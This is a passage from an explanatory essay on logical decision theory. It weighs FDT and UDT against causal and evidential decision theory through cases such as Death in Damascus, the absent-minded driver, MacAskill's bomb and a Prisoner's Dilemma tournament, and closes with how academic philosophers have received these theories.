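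But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so wanting to shoot is evidence that your aim is bad. Under Joyce's rule, you deliberate until you think there is a 25% chance that you have the lesion. Shooting and not shooting are then both worth 0, and you may do either. Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to shoot. Armendt replies that this intuition comes from stopping the deliberation after one step, because if you are now inclined not to shoot, your aim is probably good. Still, people who shoot end up with about −16.7 on average, while people who don't get 0. Joyce's rule explains how a causal agent can stop deliberating, but not why the agent should treat these options as equally good.

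### Ahmed's coin

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to decide where the man in Damascus goes. Death can predict whether the man will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. The man is almost certain to die without the coin and has an even chance of surviving with it, so Ahmed thinks he should obviously pay.

A causal agent won't buy the coin. Suppose again that life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, but that travel is now free. If the man thinks Death is in Aleppo with probability *p*, staying in Damascus is worth $1,000*p* and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000(1 − *p*). At least one of these is always $500 or more. The coin is worth $499 whatever *p* is, so it is never the best option.

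Schwarz's *Dicing with death* (2017) defends CDT by pointing out that something must break the tie and send an undecided man to one city or the other. If Death can't foresee how that happens, the man already has an even chance of surviving and would be wasting his money on the coin. Ahmed's objection therefore requires Death to be able to predict how the man's indecision will end but not how a coin will land.

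Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision even then. An undecided man knows that Death has foreseen where he will end up, so any definite choice looks better than staying undecided. But if he becomes sure that he will use the coin, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same even chance without the fee. So neither indecision nor any choice is stable. Schwarz admits that this is awkward, but asks you to imagine that using the coin means losing your arms. If you were about to lose them, you might well think it better to walk to Aleppo. Schwarz also suggests ranking the unstable options, which would put using the coin first. That would give Ahmed the answer he wants, but only by adding a rule to CDT.

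Lu argues in *On Dicing with Death* that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict people so well but not a coin. Lu thinks the intuition in favour of paying weakens once you consider possible explanations, and that causal theorists can reasonably accept that the man should refuse.

Levinstein and Soares have a further case that doesn't depend on how ties break. The man can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he first gets a conversation with the gods that he values at $1,501, so dying on Olympus is worth $500 overall. Surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is waiting, the man would do better in either Damascus or Aleppo than on Olympus, if only by a dollar:

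| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Whatever the man believes about where Death is, both cities therefore have a higher causal expected utility than the climb. A causal agent never climbs, and it dies with nothing. Evidential and FDT agents expect to meet Death wherever they go, so they climb and get $500. This case avoids the dispute about deliberation but raises the older one about Newcomb's Problem again. Someone who thinks it is rational to take both boxes because Omega has already made its prediction can defend not climbing on the same grounds, since Death has also already made a prediction.

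### How Death decides whom to warn

Yudkowsky answers the original problem with UDT and begins by asking how Death decides whom to speak to. In his version, Death foresees fatal accidents, such as the falling roof tiles that kill the man in Aleppo, rather than following people around. Death can't truthfully warn everyone who is about to die, because someone who would otherwise die in an accident in Damascus might hear the warning, flee and survive.

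Yudkowsky considers two rules Death could follow. Under both, Death warns you if you would die after hearing the warning, and otherwise says nothing. If he gives no warning, he lets any accident in your path kill you under Rule K but spares you under Rule L.

Let *d* be the chance that a fatal accident awaits you in Damascus on a given day, and *a* the chance that one awaits you in Aleppo. Assume that the two risks are independent and that you stay in Damascus unless you get a warning. Your daily risk of death is then:

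| Policy when warned | Rule K | Rule L |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | *d* | *d* |
| Flee to Aleppo | *d* + *a* − *da* | *a* |

Under Rule K, people who flee can die in either city. If they would have a fatal accident in Aleppo, Death warns them, and they flee there and die. If the only fatal accident would be in Damascus, a warning would save them, so Death says nothing and they die at home. With a 1% daily risk of an accident in each city, their daily risk of death is 1.99%, compared with 1% for people who stay. An updateless agent therefore stays in Damascus when Death warns it, even though it knows that it will die there the next day. If it were an agent that flees, it wouldn't have heard this warning, but it might already have died in Aleppo.

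Under Rule L, you face only the risk of the place you go to when warned, so you should choose the safest one you can find. Yudkowsky suggests somewhere near the emergency room of a good hospital. You will still die there if Death has warned you, but he will have had fewer chances to warn you. If you don't know which rule he follows and consider both equally likely, fleeing is better only if Aleppo is less than roughly half as dangerous as Damascus.

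An evidential agent does worse under these rules. Once it has heard the warning, it expects to die wherever it goes, so it may flee to Aleppo just because the bed there is more comfortable. Under Rule K, agents with that habit die sooner.

Yudkowsky's answer is good, but it largely addresses a different question. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man dies because Death is waiting in the city that the book names, not because an accident was going to happen there anyway. Whether the man is inclined to stay or to flee, Death can predict where he will go after a warning, write down that city and speak to him truthfully. So the difficulty that leads Yudkowsky to ask about Death's rule comes from his own retelling. His solution also needs policies to carry different risks over many days, while the man in the original has one day and no policy that will save him from an infallible Death.

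Levinstein and Soares apply FDT without changing the story in this way. If the man's algorithm produced "flee", Death would be in Aleppo, and if it produced "stay", Death would be in Damascus. He dies in both cases, so he stays and saves the dollar travel would cost. By the same reasoning, he refuses the survival ticket but buys Ahmed's coin. An evidential agent would make the same choices. The original problem may therefore count against CDT, but it gives no reason to prefer LDT to EDT.

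### The absent-minded driver

A choice can also be unstable when nobody predicts it. In Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, a driver comes to two identical intersections and can't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. Exiting at the first is worth $0, exiting at the second $4, and driving past both $1. He can choose at random, but he has to use the same odds at both because he can't tell them apart.

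If he continues with probability *p* each time, he reaches the second intersection and exits there with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and passes both with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when 4 − 6*p* = 0, so he should continue with probability 2/3, for an expected $1.33.

The problem arises when he reaches an intersection and wonders which one it is. With this plan, he always reaches the first and reaches the second two times in three. The odds that he is at the first are therefore 3:2, so the probability is 3/5 for the first and 2/5 for the second. (Arbital's page mistakenly gives 3/5 for the second.) Because he might already be at the second intersection, exiting looks more attractive than it did when he made his plan.

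Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the problem in 1997. In their analysis, the driver believes he has been continuing with probability *q*, so he thinks he is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + *q*). He keeps that belief fixed and chooses a new probability *p* for the rest of the trip. His expected payoff is

[4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² + *q*(4(1 − *p*) + *p*)] / (1 + *q*),

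which is highest at *p* = (4 − 3*q*)/6. A driver who planned on 2/3 now prefers 1/3. The plan is stable only if *p* = *q* = 4/9, which is worth just $1.19.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry objected in the same year that a driver at the first intersection can't choose now what he will do at the second. They therefore let *p* apply only to the present intersection and keep *q* for the other one:

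[4*p*(1 − *q*) + *pq* + *q*(4(1 − *p*) + *p*)] / (1 + *q*).

The payoff now changes with *p* at a rate of (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*). He should always continue if *q* is below 2/3 and always exit if it is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, every choice is equally good. Aumann and his colleagues conclude that he should follow the original plan and continue with probability 2/3, but they need the same kind of rule that makes the man in Damascus settle on a 50:50 mixture.

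Without a way to randomise, the driver faces the same loop as the man in Damascus. If he expects to continue at both intersections, he wants to exit at this one, and if he expects to exit, he wants to continue. Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that he has no stable choice at the intersection, although before setting out he could easily have made the best plan, which is to continue both times and collect $1.

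Another calculation gives about 0.53. It lets the probability of being at the first intersection vary with *p*, and maximises (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). A reader who worked this out in the comments on Wei Dai's post also explained why the driver shouldn't use it. The calculation double-counts trips that pass through both intersections, although the driver is paid only once per trip. A driver who continues with probability 0.53 earns about $1.28 per trip on average, less than with the original plan. Some still defend the figure, arguing that only it protects him from a series of bets that would guarantee a loss.

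An updateless agent avoids all this by working out the best plan and following it at each intersection. Yudkowsky thinks it strange that a rational driver should need a different and more complicated argument to reach the same 2/3. But Aumann and his colleagues do reach it, so UDT's advantage over their method here is mainly simplicity. In the comments, Wei Dai acknowledges a drawback of UDT. It gives the right answer without using the probability that the driver is at the first intersection, which he finds unsatisfying as an account of what to believe.

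## Whether the argument for logical decision theory succeeds

LDT agents usually end up richer than causal agents in these problems, and they don't have to precommit. A causal theorist can accept both points and still call the LDT agents' choices irrational. On this view, an agent that takes one box is mistaken about what its choice does. The argument in Arbital's introduction for philosophers therefore also needs the premises that LDT's counterfactuals are as legitimate as CDT's and that the problems are fair, so that doing well in them is a sign of rationality.

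### Imagining a different answer

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, an LDT agent who has already reached town reasons that it would have died in the desert if it refused to pay. This looks like a mistake, because refusing wouldn't send the agent back there.

Yudkowsky replies that nobody can check a claim about what would have happened if you had refused by inspecting that world. You need a rule to imagine what would have happened, and Pearl's method is only one such rule. LDT's rule gives the same answer about Oswald and Kennedy but a different one about the driver. Calling LDT's answer false because it differs from Pearl's assumes the point in dispute. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Counterfactuals were made for humanity, not humanity for counterfactuals." An LDT agent doesn't believe that its choice physically fills Box B. It chooses without asking what its act physically causes.

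An algorithm gives only one answer to a given problem, so every other answer you consider is logically impossible, though you don't yet know which ones those are. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 91 is prime. It equals 7 × 13, but you might not notice that straight away. If you do imagine that it's prime, you should imagine it prime in every calculation. Likewise, if 900 other people are using your algorithm to decide whether to vote, you should imagine all of you voting or all of you staying at home. He also objects to CDT because a causal agent is often wrong about what to expect even from the act it performs.

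Yudkowsky acknowledges that a causal theorist can say they are only imagining a change in one physical event. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that this involves anything impossible. When you ask what would happen if you took one box, you imagine that your algorithm told you to take one box and you did. The example of 91 is most convincing for exact copies. If Omega is right only 99% of the time, the case in which you take one box and it predicted two is unlikely but not impossible.

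Even if people are free to choose a rule for counterfactuals, LDT's supporters still have to state theirs, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has a general rule. There is no general procedure for drawing the causal graphs that TDT needs, and TDT may not work for anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places.

Another approach, proof-based decision theory, takes "my algorithm outputs this act" as a premise and works out what follows from it in a formal proof system. This works well for some programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, both find a proof and cooperate, even though the reasoning looks circular. In some other cases the method gives strange answers. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*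 (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a graphical approach and one that searches for proofs. Yudkowsky also leaves open how LDT agents should divide the gains when they bargain, and whether they could reach an equilibrium in which blackmail never pays.

Schwarz thinks the missing method is a serious gap. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If your algorithm in fact tells you to take one box, then supposing that it tells you to take two would let you derive that Box B is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. You could avoid this by refusing to draw some of the consequences, but then your probabilities would break the ordinary rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain.

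It is also unclear how much else you should imagine changing when you imagine your algorithm giving a different answer to this problem. It might give different answers to other problems too, and FDT could then recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. Schwarz asks why you shouldn't suppose only that you are the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is at least possible.

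The philosopher William MacAskill has a more basic worry, that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever yours shows none, and none wherever yours shows one. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator works out the negative of each answer. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator does the same sums as yours. Nothing inside the calculator determines which of these it is doing. MacAskill thinks the same is true of a predictor who simulates you, so whether FDT tells you to take one box would depend on how someone interprets the simulation's symbols.

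Abram Demski, who works on this family of theories, replies under MacAskill's post that other theories also face these difficulties when the agents are computer programs. He adds that UDT doesn't need logical counterfactuals in a well-specified game with one player, because it can compare policies by ordinary expected value. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another way to avoid logical counterfactuals. Its agents are uncertain about their own policies and treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. This approach captures some of the ideas behind FDT, but it is a form of EDT.

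Yudkowsky makes a good case that a rational agent needn't use CDT's counterfactuals. But the counterfactuals that logical decision theory uses instead are so far less well developed. Philosophers have detailed models of what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, and nobody has a comparable model for supposing that an algorithm's output had been different.

### Predictors who don't run your algorithm

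Someone can also predict your choice without running anything like your algorithm. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only whether you are Scottish or English. On the most natural reading of FDT, the link between your choice and the prediction is then a mere correlation, like the one between petting kittens and having toxoplasmosis, so you should take both boxes.

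*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a version of Newcomb's problem that people could carry out today. The predictor sorts participants into categories by ordinary facts about them, and predicts from what earlier participants in each category chose. If it is right 60% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. Neal thinks you should take both boxes anyway. But if FDT agents do so, they end up in the poorer group, so anyone who objects to causal decision theory because its followers are poorer must raise the same objection to FDT. FDT agents could justify taking one box by imagining that the earlier participants had also chosen differently, but Neal finds this extravagant.

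Defenders of FDT usually have a narrower case in mind. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes that agent and predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, and one-boxing follows from that. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing where this assumption fails. MacAskill objects that the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

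He also thinks this answer would make FDT's advice change too abruptly. Suppose a brain lesion affects both how people choose and whether Box B is full. Now suppose instead that a simple agent looks at the lesion to decide whether to fill the box, and that this agent gradually becomes more sophisticated. At some point a tiny change in the agent would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one.

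According to Neal, nearly perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real participant. Suppose you think the two are equally likely and care only about what the real participant wins. Taking one box adds $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and costs $1,000 if you are real. CDT therefore also recommends taking one box, for an average gain of $499,500.

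Neal finds it hard to say whether FDT has an advantage anywhere between these extremes. Parfit's driver may be the best candidate. He can tell from your face whether you have concluded that you will pay, without simulating you or relying on what people from your home town usually do.

### Rachel, Irene and fair problems

The best known defence of ending up poor comes from James Joyce, in a passage that Arbital quotes. A psychologist offers Rachel and Irene $1,000 each. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expected to refuse. Irene refuses and is rich, while Rachel accepts and has only the $1,000. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel says the psychologist knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits that she would rather have been Irene's type, because she would then have had Irene's options, but she still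 thinks that anyone with either set of options should take the $1,000.

Yudkowsky replies by comparing Omega with two other predictors. Omicron hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Upsilon fills Box B only for agents whose reason for taking one box is that the option comes first alphabetically. Both respond to which algorithm you use, so doing badly against them doesn't measure how well you choose. Omega fills Box B for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. This makes Newcomb's Problem fair by the definition in Arbital's *Fair problem class*, under which payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm.

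Rachel also says that she can't change her type now. Yudkowsky answers that her algorithm is settling her type at that moment, and that she could have been the refusing type in the same sense that anyone could have acted differently. He borrows an example from the writer Gary Drescher, in which raising your hand today settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it. In this sense you can control a fact about the past without causing anything to happen then. Rachel could agree and still think she should count only what her act causes.

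Causal theorists can also define fairness differently, so that a problem is fair if your payoff depends only on your physical act. Newcomb's Problem fails this test because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz sees no neutral way to choose between these definitions. Among people who face the same boxes with the same contents, those who take both always get $1,000 more. LDT agents do better only if you also count how often each kind of agent faces a full box.

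The philosopher Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares testing a decision theory to testing a medicine. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes wins if you compare acts while holding the contents of the boxes fixed. But if you give people different theories before the prediction, those whose theory recommends taking one box usually get the million. Greene favours testing theories rather than acts, because he thinks it would be odd if being rational made people less successful than others with the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck.

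Greene's fairness condition is close to Yudkowsky's. You can't judge CDT by what happens to its agents when a demon kills them, just as you can't judge a drug by a trial in which someone poisoned every patient who took it. He also rejects the charge that the psychologist rewards irrationality, since the reward is for a predicted refusal.

But Greene's argument doesn't fully support LDT. If someone predicted your choice before you were born, your adopting a theory can't have affected the prediction. Greene thinks such a case tests whatever produced you, not your rationality. An FDT agent may still take one box in such a case. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

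Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, similarly compares theories by imagining a whole population made to follow each one. Under certain assumptions, another new theory performs best, one that tells you to maximise your own estimate of your counterfactual utility. So you can judge theories by their results without choosing LDT.

### Ninety-nine logical agents and one causal agent

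Wei Dai proposed a case in which a causal decision theory (CDT) agent does better than logical decision theory (LDT) agents. In Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT*, 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent each play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against every other player. A player gets 3 for betraying someone who cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both betray and 0 for cooperating with someone who betrays them.

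The LDT agents cooperate, because if one of them betrayed, they all would. Each gets 98 × 2 = 196 points from the other LDT agents and nothing from the causal agent. The causal agent betrays everyone and does better, with 99 × 3 = 297 points. Cooperating was still a good choice for the LDT agents, because each player would get only 99 points if they all betrayed each other.

The two kinds of agent don't face quite the same opponents here, so Yudkowsky also considers a newcomer who joins 98 LDT agents. The newcomer's score would be:

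| Newcomer | If it cooperates | If it betrays |
|---|---|---|
| LDT agent | 196 | 98 |
| CDT agent | 196 | 294 |

Yudkowsky points out that an agent doesn't need CDT to gain the causal agent's advantage. An agent using a slightly different form of LDT might not see its choice as linked to the others' choices. It would then also betray them and get 294, and it would do better than a causal agent in other Newcomblike problems. He also argues that the tournament is unfair to the LDT newcomer. The other 98 players copy its choice but not the causal agent's, so the same act leads to different payoffs, as the right-hand column shows.

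That second reply also applies to voting. If 700 like-minded LDT agents turn out and win an election, a causal agent who shares their preferences can stay at home and enjoy the result. If the tournament is unfair because the other players' choices correlate with those of only one kind of agent, then so is the election, which Yudkowsky calls the most realistic Newcomblike problem. If he instead treats both as fair tests, he has to accept that LDT agents don't always do best.

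Yudkowsky gives up the claim that LDT agents do well on every problem that is fair to CDT agents, and on other problems too. Suppose a $20 bill is lying in the street, and Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if LDT agents would pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the money, while a CDT agent takes it and thinks both agents had the same opportunity. Yudkowsky grants that this example refutes strict dominance, and that the tournament seems a fairly natural case in which CDT agents do better.

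Schwarz's example of a reluctant parent follows the same pattern. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT follower with the same father also exists, but can stay childless and happy.

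### A box with a bomb in it

In MacAskill's best-known objection, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or anyone else's behaviour.

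Under FDT, you should take Left. If your algorithm output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would have been no bomb. As a policy, taking Left saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in a trillion trillion times, so it has the higher expected value unless your life is worth more than $10²⁶. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks you should obviously pay the $100. He defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option with the best outcome when you know exactly what each option will bring.

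This principle also counts against taking one box when you can see the million, and against paying the driver once you are safely in town. Anyone who accepts LDT's advice in those cases has already rejected the principle. Rejecting it has much worse consequences in the bomb case, which still satisfies Yudkowsky's definition of fairness because the predictor responds only to which box you would take.

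Demski defends taking Left by asking how people come to face the bomb. The predictor's error rate implies that the situation could have turned out in other ways, and he thinks you should judge a policy across all of them. MacAskill objects that by this standard you should eat an avocado sandwich because you used to expect to prefer avocado, even after finding that you prefer hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by your earlier beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. This answers the sandwich objection, but it gives someone who sees the bomb no independent reason to care about the cases in which there is no bomb.

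Another commenter, who also favours UDT, thinks a version of the objection works against humans. If the simulation sees no bomb, you can infer from seeing one that you are the real person and the predictor has made a mistake, so you can take Right under UDT. If the simulation sees one too, you might be the simulation. Under UDT you then act for the benefit of both versions of yourself, but many people care only about the one who is about to burn.

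Schwarz thinks it would be "insane" not to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, even if people who refuse receive fewer threats. He accepts that purely selfish people might do better over their lives by following FDT, but he would rather change what they care about. An agent that follows causal decision theory will refuse to pay blackmail if it has enough pride, and will cooperate with its copy if it cares about the copy.

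MacAskill instead uses CDT to judge both acts and characters. On his view, it can be right to betray someone in a Prisoner's Dilemma and also right to be a person who wouldn't, if others can tell what sort of person you are. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) likewise holds that the two sides are answering different questions. Yudkowsky would object that this splits rationality in two, but MacAskill and the 2026 paper both treat that as less strange than taking the box with the bomb.

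### The reception among philosophers

MacAskill wrote his critique because many people in the LessWrong community took FDT seriously and academic decision theorists did not. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revisions. Schwarz says the main problem was that the presentation wasn't clear and accurate enough. FDT did reach a leading journal in May 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* (2024) brought it to the Amsterdam Colloquium, an academic conference.

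The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers about Newcomb's Problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that 39.0% of the 1,071 who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% favoured one box and 30.8% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Specialists were less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the figures, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Some one-boxers may support EDT, so the share favouring one box doesn't measure support for LDT.
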